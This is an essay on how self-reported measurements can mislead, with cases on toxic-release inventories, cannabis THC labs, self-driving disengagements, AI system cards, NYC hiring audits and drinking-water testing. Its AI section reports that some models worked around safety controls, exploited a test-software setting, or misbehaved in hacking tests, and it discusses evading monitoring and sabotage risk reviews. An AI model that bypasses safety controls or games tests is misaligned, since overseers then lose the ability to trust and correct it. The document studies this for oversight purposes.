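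Other evidence is more favorable to the inventory. Its first digits fit Benford's law well overall, which is evidence against widespread fabrication. Minnesota searched for plants that had failed to report and found many, but most were small polluters and barely affected the totals. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) applied digit tests to reports from before and after a change in the rules for lead. They concluded that the reports had become more accurate, and called this a puzzle.

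Defenders of the inventory can accept most of these criticisms, because they care more about how publication affected companies than about the precision of the figures, and a rough estimate can embarrass a company as much as a precise one. In 1988, shortly before the first reports became public, the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90%. Hamilton had found in earlier research that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million each in stock market value when newspapers first had the data in June 1989.

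It is harder to show that disclosure caused the decline in releases. Bui's *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* examines the common belief that it did for oil refineries, which also faced new federal air-pollution rules in the 1990s. The circuit-board makers in Bui's *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment* had to give up several cleaning solvents in the same years under an international treaty to protect the ozone layer. The defence is also somewhat circular, since the main evidence that companies cut their releases is their own reports.

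The inventory is therefore more useful for comparing plants than for tracking one plant over time. If one plant reports releasing a million pounds and another reports a thousand, no plausible choice of emission factor would reverse their order. But a 20% fall in either plant's reported releases could come entirely from a change in how it estimates them.

### Cannabis: choosing the laboratory

Cannabis laboratories do take measurements. Their clients, however, can choose between laboratories after comparing the results.

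Washington and Nevada both require growers to have their cannabis flower tested for THC, its main intoxicant. Both states define total THC as the THC already in the flower plus 0.877 times the THCA, an acid that turns into THC when heated. Flower with 0.7% THC and 22% THCA therefore counts as 20.0% total THC. Neither state prescribes a particular method for measuring the two compounds.

Stronger cannabis flower sells for more, and many shops will not stock any below 20% THC. Growers pay for the tests, as manufacturers did at Industrial Bio-Test, and can take their next batch to another laboratory if they dislike a result. *The frequency distribution of reported THC concentrations of legal cannabis flower products* (Zoorob, 2021) quotes a laboratory executive who said clients were "telling us straight up that they're making decisions based on cannabinoid results".

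Labels can become too high in such a market even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose a batch of flower contains 20% THC, and three laboratories using different methods would measure 18%, 20% and 22%, which is right on average. If all the growers move to the laboratory that measures 22%, every label will be too high, and the one that measures 18% will close unless it revises its method to get higher results.

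Jikomes and Zoorob (2018), in *The Cannabinoid Content of Legal Cannabis in Washington State Varies Systematically*, obtained Washington's test results from June 2014 to May 2017 through a public records request. An industry analyst later helped them discover that the data contained duplicates. Their *Author Correction* (2020) reduced the number of results from 304,123 to 215,285 but did not change the conclusions.

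According to the corrected figures, the median THC content of ordinary high-THC flower ranged from 17.6% to 23.1% across the six largest laboratories. A randomly chosen result from the laboratory with the highest median would exceed one from the laboratory with the lowest 82% of the time.

The gap between laboratories remained when Jikomes and Zoorob compared results for the same strain from the same grower and adjusted for the test date, to check whether the laboratory reporting the most THC had simply received stronger flower. Laboratories that reported more THC in flower also tended to report more in concentrates, such as waxes. Laboratories also differed in how often they found almost no CBD, another compound in cannabis, so a non-detect result depended partly on which laboratory tested the sample.

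Jikomes and Zoorob thought differences in method were the likely cause, but noted that the results were also consistent with reports of deliberate inflation. The laboratories that reported lower values agreed better with independent measurements, which had put flower in Seattle at about 19%. However, a badly calibrated instrument could cause an honest laboratory to report high values year after year, so the comparison could not show whether any laboratory had inflated its results deliberately.

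Zoorob's 2021 study came closer to separating honest error from altered results by looking at the 20% line. The line matters to shops but has no biological meaning, so the number of results at each level should change smoothly around it. An honest laboratory that reads 10% too high shifts all its results upwards, and the curve stays smooth. A laboratory that changes 19.7% to 20.1% to please a client leaves too few results just below the line and too many just above it.

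In Nevada, the frequency of results jumped by about 43% at the threshold, and in Washington by about 17%. Zoorob then compared Washington's busiest laboratory with two large ones whose licences the state had suspended for testing irregularities. He repeated the comparison using only growers who had sent flower to both.

| Jump in the frequency of results at 20% THC | All growers | Growers who used both |
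|---|---|---|
| Two suspended laboratories | 47% | 52% |
| Busiest laboratory | 1% | 2% |

The jump at 20% did not appear at the busiest laboratory, as it would have if growers had bred or selected their plants to reach exactly that level. This points to the suspended laboratories as the source. Zoorob still calls the evidence suggestive, because a statistical pattern cannot show who altered a result or how.

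Researchers have also obtained cannabis and retested it. *Uncomfortably high* (Schwabe, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) tested 23 flower samples from ten Colorado dispensaries and found an average of about 15% THC. Around 70% of the labels overstated the THC by more than 15%, according to The Conversation's *Lab tests show THC potency inflated on retail marijuana in Colorado*. *Evaluation of dispensaries' cannabis flowers for accuracy of labeling of cannabinoids content* found that only 32 of 107 samples from Colorado, Oregon and California came within 20% of the label. The highest THC content on a label was 58.2%, but no sample contained more than 36.6%.

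These retests also have weaknesses. THC can break down in storage, as *Commercial Cannabis Product Testing* acknowledges, so flower may have matched its label when it left the first laboratory. Some of the testers also had an interest in the result. Infinite Chemical Analysis Labs, a Californian laboratory, was checking its competitors' work when it tested more than 150 samples from shop shelves in 2022. It found that 87% contained less THC than their labels stated, according to mg Magazine's *California Labs Aren't Keeping Up with New Regulations*.

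A larger Colorado study found that nearly half of flower labels were inaccurate, mostly because they were too high, but that 96% of labels on concentrates were accurate (University of Colorado Boulder's *Can weed labels be trusted?* (2025)). Some of this difference probably arises because the buds on a single plant vary, while an oil is much the same throughout the jar, so two careful testers can easily disagree about flower. But uneven buds should produce about as many labels that are too low as too high, so they do not explain why most of the errors favoured the seller.

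Jikomes later became more certain of the cause. In *Weed buyer beware* (2022), he attributed the inflation largely to fraud rather than incompetence.

### What happened when California imposed a method

California tried to remove the differences in method by requiring a standard test in a 2021 law, SB 544. The Department of Cannabis Control's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2022) argued that a common method would make labels more accurate and consistent.

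Laboratory managers were doubtful. At a public hearing in August 2022, at least six speakers warned that the proposed rules would not stop fraud (Cannabis Business Times). Some expected honest laboratories to spend time and money on the new method while other laboratories kept inflating their results. Their doubts have some support in the department's document, according to which most laboratories already used the same type of instrument. The standard method would set how laboratories prepared the flower and calibrated the instrument, but it could not stop someone from entering a higher number afterwards.

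Only 12 of California's 37 cannabis laboratories were ready when the method became compulsory for dried flower on January 1, 2024, according to MJBizDaily's *Two-thirds of California marijuana labs can't test flower after rule change* (2024). A week later, 18 complied. By September, 27 laboratories had active licences. Regulators had taken away four licences since the previous December, and some owners may have closed their laboratories to avoid penalties.

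MJBizDaily's *Fourth California marijuana testing lab loses license as crackdown continues* (2024) reports that the department accused the laboratory of inflating THC in all four cases. ProForma Labs had reported 24% THC for flower that the state measured at 16%. The department also alleged that the director of Verity Analytics declared samples free of pesticides by looking at the instrument's trace, without applying any scientific criterion. A customer would have had no way to tell those results from real non-detects.

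California suspended BelCosta Labs in April 2025. According to MJBizDaily's *California shutters marijuana testing lab for 7 alleged violations* (2025), the lab had reported exactly 24.5% THC for two batches that the state measured at 17.4% and 14.7%. California allows a variance of 10%. BelCosta's managers denied wrongdoing and thought the state might have singled them out.

The regulators needed retests to make these accusations, and the common method makes retests more persuasive. When every laboratory had its own method, one that reported 24% could blame a different retest result on a difference in technique. That excuse is much weaker if the state has followed the same written steps. But a standard method does little for enforcement if nobody repeats the tests. In 2024, a laboratory president in Florida complained that the state had no programme for verifying results and had left its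 testing equipment in boxes for years.

The Californian cases do not show whether the average label improved, because regulators did not choose the laboratories they punished at random. The department evidently thinks the problem persists. In June 2026, it proposed new rules against "lab shopping", under which every party to a transfer of cannabis would have to approve it in the state's tracking system before the goods could move. The department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking Action* (2026) estimates that reducing the inflation of THC levels on labels would save consumers about $10.6 million a year (range $4.9 million to $17.6 million) that they now pay for THC they do not get.

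### Self-driving cars: an event without a clear definition

California's rules for testing self-driving cars defined a disengagement as the car's autonomous mode switching off, either because the technology had failed or because safety required the human driver to take over at once. But the rules left each company to decide when safety required a takeover.

Google's first report covered September 2014 to November 2015 and listed 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles. In 272 of them the technology detected a fault, and in the other 69 the driver took over for safety. Google left out many thousands of other switches out of autonomous mode because it considered them routine. Delphi, a car parts maker, reported 405 disengagements in under 17,000 miles, including precautionary ones, such as when a driver wanted to give a cyclist more room.

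By these figures, Google's cars went about 1,240 miles between disengagements and Delphi's about 41. Google's technology may well have been better, but nobody could tell how much of the thirtyfold difference came from how the two companies counted disengagements.

Apple later cut its reported disengagement rate from more than one per mile to about one in 2,000 miles by changing what it counted. Until the middle of 2018, it recorded almost every switch out of autonomous mode. It then began to count only "important" ones, which might have led to an accident or a traffic violation. Apple explained the change in its report, but anyone who saw only the two rates would have thought that its cars had improved enormously.

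Even with a perfect definition of a disengagement, companies' rates would not have been comparable, because California never set a standard route. A car that circles a quiet suburb meets fewer difficulties than one that crosses San Francisco at rush hour. Drivers also differ in how soon they take over. Suppose two identical cars approach a badly parked lorry. If one driver takes over 50 metres away, that company reports a disengagement, even though the other driver waits and the car steers round the lorry by itself.

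A company that wanted a better rate could therefore choose easier roads or tell its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would have made the testing more dangerous. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, complained in 2020 that the figures gave no relevant insight into what its technology could do, even though its own rate was among the best.

California dropped the reports in rules it adopted on April 28, 2026. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It also says the old duty covered any switch out of autonomous mode, including routine and precautionary ones. Google, one of the leading companies, had left those out of its first report, so it and the department appear to have read the rule differently.

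Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because of a system failure, defined as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from driving reliably. Manufacturers suggested this measure, arguing that the old one made important events hard to find among trivial ones. The new measure is narrower, but a company still has to decide why its driver took over. If a car misreads a police officer's hand signal, the driver may have to intervene even though no part has broken, and the definition doesn't make clear whether that is a malfunction.

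Besides this measure, the new rules require companies to report the miles they drive and more types of collision, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must also provide data on hard braking and on vehicles that become stuck (CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*). A sensor can record hard braking regardless of the driver's judgment, so the braking figures should be easier to compare if companies use the same cut-off.

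Manufacturers must also describe their safety case. The department accepts that no single safety standard exists for automated driving, so it asks each company to explain which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports its conclusions. After more than a decade of counting disengagements, California has moved towards letting companies choose their own methods instead of prescribing a standard test drive.

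### Telling honest errors from strategic ones

Errors that mostly favor the firm are a sign of possible cheating but not proof of it, because honest errors can also lean one way. Cannabis labels that are mostly too high look suspicious, for example, but THC that breaks down in storage also makes labels look inflated. Similarly, Laboratory A's weak acid in the cocoa example always made the powder look cleaner.

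Results cluster just above 20%, a commercially important number, at one laboratory but not at another that tests flower from the same growers. Neither storage nor poor calibration can explain this difference, which is the clearest sign of strategic behaviour in the three episodes. The gap between the average readings of two of the Washington laboratories, 17.6% and 18.1%, is much weaker evidence because ordinary differences in method could easily produce it.

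Regulators could get still better evidence by sending laboratories samples that aren't identified as checks. Jikomes and Zoorob recommend that states regularly send the same disguised sample to several laboratories. Suppose a laboratory reports 24% for a grower's flower but 20% when an unknown customer with no stake in the result submits the same batch. Its method works, so it must have treated the grower differently. If it reports 24% both times, the method is probably at fault, and training or recalibration may fix it.

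For toxic releases, most of the error was probably honest, because the law allowed companies to estimate without specifying a method. The errors in the lead and nitric acid figures are less likely to have been honest. EPA's monitors at least gave outsiders measurements that the plants did not control. An instrument in the chimney would have been better, since it would have excluded pollution from other sources.

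Outsiders could not make such a check on disengagements. The differences between Google, Delphi and Apple look like honest disagreements about what to count, and Google and Apple disclosed that they left events out. But a company that had quietly told its drivers to wait longer before taking over would have filed a report that looked just as respectable. An investigator would have needed the companies' driving logs and instructions to drivers to distinguish honest disagreement from manipulation, and the annual reports contained neither.

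## What AI developers have reported so far

AI developers publish far more about their tests than self-driving car companies did. Leading developers usually publish a system card with each model they release, which describes the model's tests and safeguards and can run to more than 200 pages. Some of the testing now has a legal purpose. Anthropic, for example, has a single compliance framework for California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice.

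### Two biology reports from the same week

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. It came out on September 1, 2026, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed two days later. Both companies sort biological danger into two tiers. A model reaches the lower tier if it could meaningfully help someone with little training make a known weapon, and the higher tier if it could give experts the scarce skill they need to create a new one.

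| | Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for known weapons | Virology questions, two long planning tasks, a DNA-screening test | Virology questions, three other tests of laboratory troubleshooting |
| Tests for new weapons | RNA design, virus-shell prediction | Virus-shell prediction, three other prediction tests |
| Work with human experts | Red-teaming, a 16-hour team exercise | Red-teaming, earlier laboratory studies |
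| Elicitation | Time and computing limits stated for the design tests; some scores from an earlier version without safeguards | Tools listed for some tests, but no time limits; some scores from a version without safeguards |
| Human baseline | Average virologist; 57 specialists for RNA design | 80th-percentile expert for virology; none for the prediction tests |
| Number of attempts | Eight per model on the design tests | Not stated for the biology tests |
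| Verdict | Treated as lower tier, not higher | Treated as lower tier, not higher |
| Withheld | Test questions, biological data, sample answers | Test questions, biological data, sample answers |

The companies have the same good reason to withhold their questions as the US government has to keep its hacking tasks secret. But the cards also omit details that readers need to judge which model is more dangerous.

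### One virology test, several scores

Both companies used the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks. OpenAI's version has 322 questions about laboratory problems. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1%.

Whether Astra outscored Mythos 5.1 depends on how Astra's refusals to answer are counted. Mythos scored 58%. Astra scored 55.8% with refusals counted as wrong answers. OpenAI also gives a score of 63.1%, which counts them as right, on the cautious assumption that a model that refuses could have answered. The gap between Astra's two scores implies that it refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those questions out would give 55.8 / 92.7, or about 60%.

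Anthropic does not explain how it counted refusals in this test. It is also unclear which version of Mythos scored 58%, because Anthropic writes in one place that it ran all these evaluations on the final version and in another that several scores come from an earlier version without safeguards.

The test software also affects scores. Anthropic had recently updated its copy of the test to work with newer models' settings. Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Mythos 5 by 59% to 56% on the old copy but lost by 55% to 59% on the new one. If a software update can reverse the order of two models from one company, a two-point gap between models from different companies is very weak evidence that one is better.

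SecureBio also ran the test itself on a pre-release version of Astra, which scored 57.8% with refused questions left out. If an outside tester ran both companies' models this way, readers could compare them properly.

In both cards, the model scored more than twice the virologists' average no matter how one counts refusals, so both companies had good reason to assume that their models had reached the lower tier. Like these scores, the toxic-release figures supported only rough conclusions.

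In another of OpenAI's tests, the result depended on how OpenAI counted refusals. The test has 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI's warning threshold is 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%. It refused or only partly answered another 16, and counting those as correct raises the score to 54, or 90%. OpenAI published both figures and relied on the higher one. Publishing only the lower figure would have been accurate, but it would have suggested that Astra was below the threshold.

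### Two tests with the same name

Both companies also report a test called "AAV capsid packaging prediction", which they developed with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. AAV is a harmless virus used to carry gene therapy into cells, and the capsid is its outer shell. The model has to predict how well altered shells will assemble. The companies treat this skill as an early sign that a model could help design new viruses.

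| | Anthropic's version | OpenAI's version |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with known results | None in the main version | 5,000 |
| Shells to predict | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Web search | No | Yes |
| Threshold | Beat a simple use of ESM-2 | 0.600 |
| Result | Above the threshold | 0.528, below the threshold |

The scores are on different scales. Anthropic measures how often the model ranks a working shell above a failed one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. OpenAI measures how closely the model's ranking matches the true one, so guessing scores 0. Astra's 0.528 is moderately good on OpenAI's scale but would be barely better than guessing on Anthropic's.

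The thresholds are even harder to compare. Anthropic's threshold is the score that ESM-2, a freely available AI model trained on proteins, gets when used in a simple way. In OpenAI's version of the test, a simple use of ESM-2 scores 0.288, so Astra would easily have exceeded a threshold like Anthropic's. OpenAI set a much higher one after consulting experts. The results alone therefore show that Mythos crossed a warning line and Astra did not, although both beat ESM-2.

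### How the companies reached their verdicts

Crossing that line did not put Mythos in the higher tier. The model also did better on average than three-quarters of the 57 specialists at designing RNA sequences, another of Anthropic's warning signs. But Anthropic considers automated tests "necessary but not sufficient" for a verdict, and it gave a lot of weight to the opinions of people who had worked with the model.

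Experts disagreed about how much the model helped. They rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (insights that few people in the world could provide). Two chemistry experts thought its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, while a third gave it 0. The biology experts' median rating was 2.

In the team exercise, five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The two teams that included plant disease specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists'. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

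Despite these results, Anthropic decided that Mythos cannot replace scarce experts, which is how it defines the higher tier. The model rarely produced new ideas, made overoptimistic plans and made mistakes that only an expert would notice. However, most people in these exercises used an earlier version without safeguards, and Anthropic suspects that this version's weaknesses were somewhat worse than those of the released model. The exercises may therefore have understated what Mythos can do, and Anthropic accepts that this modestly reduces its confidence. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the decision using public evidence, pointed out that it depends heavily on labour-intensive work with human experts.

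Anthropic released the next version ten weeks later (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In a new biology exercise, graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days without Mythos 5.2. The estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached the higher tier. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agrees but asks how high the estimate would have to be to change that decision. He also doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

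OpenAI's verdict is easier to follow because it set a threshold for each of its four prediction tests, and Astra reached none of them. On a test of how changes to a human protein affect its function, for example, Astra scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. But OpenAI calls the thresholds preliminary. It set three of them after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it does not say whether it had already seen Astra's scores. If it had, the thresholds are open to the same suspicion as EPA's revised criteria for its hormone tests.

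OpenAI acknowledged flaws in two older tests that it is retiring. In one, the model had to identify which of five proteins bind to a target, without being told that only one does. Some interim versions of the model worked this out from a setting in the test software whose name contained "single true". The other test scored DNA designs against another AI model's predictions instead of laboratory measurements, so a high score could just mean that the tested model had copied the predicting model's mistakes.

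Anthropic also plans to drop its DNA-screening test because a good score may not mean that the design would work. Outsiders would have struggled to find these faults. Supporters of early reporting predicted that developers' reports would contain useful and sometimes embarrassing facts, and the two cards do.

However, each replacement makes a company's models harder to compare over time. Elsewhere in its card, OpenAI warns that safety scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because the test data and grading change.

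### What other developers disclose

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose more than most of their competitors. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, compared what eight developers had published about elicitation with what the EU's Code of Practice asks for. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described at least some of their elicitation methods. The institute's table lists only "Not Mentioned" for Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

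This is a kind of non-detect. A developer may have put great effort into elicitation without writing about it, and companies that had not signed the Code had not promised to follow it. But xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, and a reader of its published material could not have told a thorough test from a light one.

Even the three more open developers described their effort in ways that are difficult to compare. Anthropic reported results from five attempts at its long virology tasks, OpenAI from twelve attempts at hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind from 10 to 50 attempts in its hacking tests. The number matters a great deal if a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has this chance of succeeding at least once:

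| Attempts | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0.9 | 10% |
| 5 | 1 − 0.9^5 | 41% |
| 12 | 1 − 0.9^12 | 72% |
| 50 | 1 − 0.9^50 | 99% |

Readers can allow for this if a report gives the number of attempts. The Future of Life Institute noted that OpenAI's GPT-5 system card mentioned other techniques, such as custom training and prompting, but didn't specify which tests used them.

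Reporting checklists are an attempt to solve this problem. Under STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, developers would explain why a test is relevant to a real threat, how they built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how hard they tried to elicit its abilities. The standard also covers human baselines and how the developer interpreted the results. STREAM draws on consultation with 23 experts, including some from AI companies.

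Such a checklist, fully completed, would have shown which version of Mythos scored 58% and how Anthropic treated refusals. The two virus-shell results would still not have been comparable, because the companies ran different tests. SB 53 requires neither a common test nor a checklist.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Outside reviewers with access to confidential material have been able to assess more than readers of the public documents can. The longest series of these reviews concerns misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend, for example by sabotaging the developer's research.

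In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the risk of AI sabotage contributing to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". They published the report as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. METR, an evaluation organisation, saw drafts with and without redactions and published its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) at the same time.

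Anthropic continued the arrangement for later models. METR (2026) reviewed the February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, then reviewed the changes in a revised version it received in March. It expected Anthropic to make the same changes to the public report, and promised another review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion. Without that promise, Anthropic could have obtained a favourable review and then published a different report.

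By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributes to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during hacking tests. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR agreed, as a best guess, that the risk had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. METR gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

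The reason for judging a model safe matters as much as the judgment, since a model that is safe only because its abilities are limited may become unsafe when its developer improves it. An argument based on good training or strong monitoring could still hold after the improvement.

Anthropic's case that its models behave well depends partly on monitoring how its own staff use them. In the September system card, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored responses, apparently just to finish the user's task. The monitoring found no cases of deliberate underperformance on tests or long-term deception. However, examples that Anthropic left out of the public risk report led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. If METR is right, finding no deception is less reassuring than it seems, and the public had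 no way to know this.

Anthropic also redacted evidence relevant to a dispute about how much AI is speeding up its research. One of the company's danger thresholds is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress because of AI. In September, Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, based partly on internal measures it redacted from the public risk report. In early November, METR estimated the speed-up at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz objected when Anthropic again concluded, in its next system card, that it had not crossed the threshold.

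Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative from the published version of METR's assessment, because that evidence could help other developers speed up. On November 10, the day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed. Outsiders could see how close the estimate was to the threshold but could not check most of the evidence behind it.

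Outside testers can also run out of time. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra had abilities that might help it evade monitoring. But the institute could not complete its tests on longer tasks, and it made no claim about whether monitoring would work in practice. OpenAI published these limits along with the findings.

### Bias audits of hiring tools in New York City

Most legal duties to report on the largest AI models are too new to have much of a compliance record. New York City's law on hiring software, Local Law 144, has a longer one, having taken effect on January 1, 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year and post a summary of the results online.

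The law required auditors to look for differences between groups but left a city department to define the calculation. The department adopted its final rules in April 2023, three months after the law took effect, and began enforcing them that July. The rules require an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. This ratio is the tool's selection rate for the group divided by its rate for the group it selects most often.

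Suppose a tool screens 300 men and 200 women and selects 120 of the men and 60 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no pass mark.

The rules set the formula, but they also leave employers a choice of data, so they don't fully determine what is measured. An employer that gives its own records to the auditor may rely on an audit that combines them with records from other users of the same tool. If the tool selected 1,000 of 2,000 men and 960 of 2,000 women for the other employers, the combined rates are 48.7% and 46.4%. The ratio then rises from the employer's own 0.75 to 0.95, and the employer could lawfully post the higher figure.

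In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool is not covered if recruiters weigh its score equally with other factors. Each employer decides whether its tool is covered and does not have to publish its reasoning. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether an employer without a posted audit is breaking the law or exempt from it, a situation that Wright, Muenster and colleagues called "null compliance".

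Some employers may have withheld bad results. Jacob Metcalf, who co-wrote the study, said that auditors had described clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it because the numbers were bad. This would make financial sense. The city fines employers up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, while a published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. The fines can build up daily, but only if the city notices that an audit is missing.

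The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) found that city officials had checked 32 companies for compliance with the city's law on automated hiring tools and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about these tools to the city's 311 helpline did not reach the department that enforces the law.

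## Whether loose reporting leads to a sound method

When a law lets companies choose the test method, their reports allow little more than rough comparisons. Supporters of early reporting can accept this because they predict the reports will eventually lead to a proper test.

Four cases follow this sequence closely enough to test the prediction: a parasite in American drinking water, greenhouse gases from oil and gas, harmful chemicals in tobacco, and Chinese chatbots. Only the drinking-water case clearly ended with a sound method, and it had started with a bad method rather than none.

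### Counting a parasite with a weak test

*Cryptosporidium* is highly resistant to chlorine and causes a stomach illness that can kill people with weakened immune systems. In 1993 it got into Milwaukee's drinking water and made an estimated 403,000 people ill, at least 50 of whom died.

At the time, EPA had only local and regional studies of how common the parasite was in rivers and lakes that supply drinking water. The Information Collection Rule of 1996 required utilities serving at least 100,000 people to test their untreated water every month for 18 months. They all used the same method, which was the best available. But when scientists added known numbers of parasites to water samples during the survey, laboratories recovered an average of only 12%, according to EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* (2006).

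The utilities made 5,838 measurements and detected no *Cryptosporidium* in 93% of them (Messner, 2011, *LT2 Round 1 Cryptosporidium Occurrence*). At 196 of the 350 treatment plants, they detected none in any sample.

### How much a non-detect proved

The number of parasites that a laboratory should expect to count in a sample is:

expected count = concentration × volume examined × share recovered

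If the parasites are randomly distributed in the water, the chance of counting none is e^(−expected count), where e is about 2.718. The table compares a weak test with a better one. The inputs are illustrative, but EPA measured the two recovery rates.

| Parasites per litre | Test | Expected count | Chance of a non-detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 litres, 12% recovered | 0.18 | 84% |
| 0.5 | 10 litres, 43% recovered | 2.15 | 12% |
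| 0.05 | 3 litres, 12% recovered | 0.018 | 98% |
| 0.05 | 10 litres, 43% recovered | 0.215 | 81% |

A utility using the weak test on a lake with 0.05 parasites per litre would have a 72% chance of getting 18 non-detects in 18 months (e^(−0.018 × 18)). If it did, it might well conclude that the lake was clean. With the better test and two samples a month for a year, the chance of finding no parasites would be below 1%.

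The weak test is still good enough for a national estimate. If all 5,838 samples came from water like this, laboratories would count about 105 parasites in total. Officials who knew that the test recovered 12% of parasites could estimate the true average with a random error of around 10%. The real error would be larger, because recovery varies from sample to sample and parasites are not spread so evenly. Even so, EPA concluded that the method was adequate for national estimates, though not for judging a particular site.

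This correction is possible only because somebody had measured the recovery rate. Without that measurement, officials could not have told whether a 93% non-detect rate meant clean water or a poor test.

### From the survey to a rule

EPA developed a better method and used it in a follow-up survey of 87 plants, which tested their water twice a month for a year. Laboratories now recovered 43% of the added parasites. The share of samples with no detected parasites fell to 86%, and the share of plants that never found a parasite fell from 56% to 21%. The method still missed more than half the parasites, so *ICR SS protozoan data site-by-site* cautions that the survey's results are "not fully quantified".

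The two surveys changed EPA's view of the problem. They found about 0.05 parasites per litre in the typical source, nearly 50 times fewer than the older studies had suggested, but levels varied widely from place to place. Only a minority of utilities therefore needed extra treatment.

EPA's January 2006 rule follows from this. It requires larger utilities to test their source water for two years with the better method, and the average parasite concentration determines which of four categories a filtered supply belongs to. Supplies in the cleanest category need no further treatment. For the other three, utilities must remove a further 90% to 99.7% of the parasites. Small utilities that filter their water start with a cheaper test for the bacterium *E. coli*, and test for the parasite only if *E. coli* levels are too high.

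One part of the rule is based only on data from the weak method, because only the first survey covered utilities that do not filter their water. Their sources contained about a tenth as many parasites as those of other utilities. But filtration plants remove about 99.9% of parasites, so the unfiltered supplies would still deliver about 100 times as many to the tap. The rule requires these utilities to kill at least 99% of the parasites.

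By October 2011, utilities had reported 39,676 samples under the new rule, and 92.9% were non-detects. The first survey had almost exactly the same share, but the new method recovers more than three times as many parasites, so the later non-detects are much better evidence of clean water. The average concentration was 0.016 per litre, compared with 0.053 in the follow-up survey. Only 4.7% of sites reached the level that triggers extra treatment, compared with the 14% Messner would have expected. The data were still incomplete, but they suggest EPA had overestimated the problem even with the better method.

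This is the best example for the reporting-first position, but it supports starting with a poor method much more than starting with none. Early reports led to a better rule within ten years, and utilities then used a test good enough to show that the rule's estimates were too high. But EPA had not let utilities choose their own methods. It required them all to use the same weak test, measured how weak it was, and already planned to use the results to write a second rule.

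### Greenhouse gases: a temporary exemption that kept returning

EPA set the methods for greenhouse gas reporting at the start and then let companies delay using some of them. In November 2010 it published equations for calculating emissions from oil and gas operations, starting with the year 2011. A company that could not yet measure an input to an equation could use a "best available monitoring method" instead, which could be supplier data, instruments that did not meet the new specifications, engineering calculations or other company records. For example, a gas producer without a suitable meter could estimate a well's flow from old records and use that estimate in EPA's equation.

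The exemption was supposed to give companies time to prepare, but it lasted, in one form or another, for years:

- In April 2011, after industry groups asked EPA to reconsider the rule, it extended the period of automatic use by 90 days, to September 30.
- In September 2011, EPA extended automatic use to the end of the year and to more kinds of equipment. Companies could also apply to continue in 2012 and later, with each approval lasting a year at most.
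- In May 2013, EPA moved the application deadline forward by three months but continued to accept requests for later years (EPA's *Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule* (2013)).
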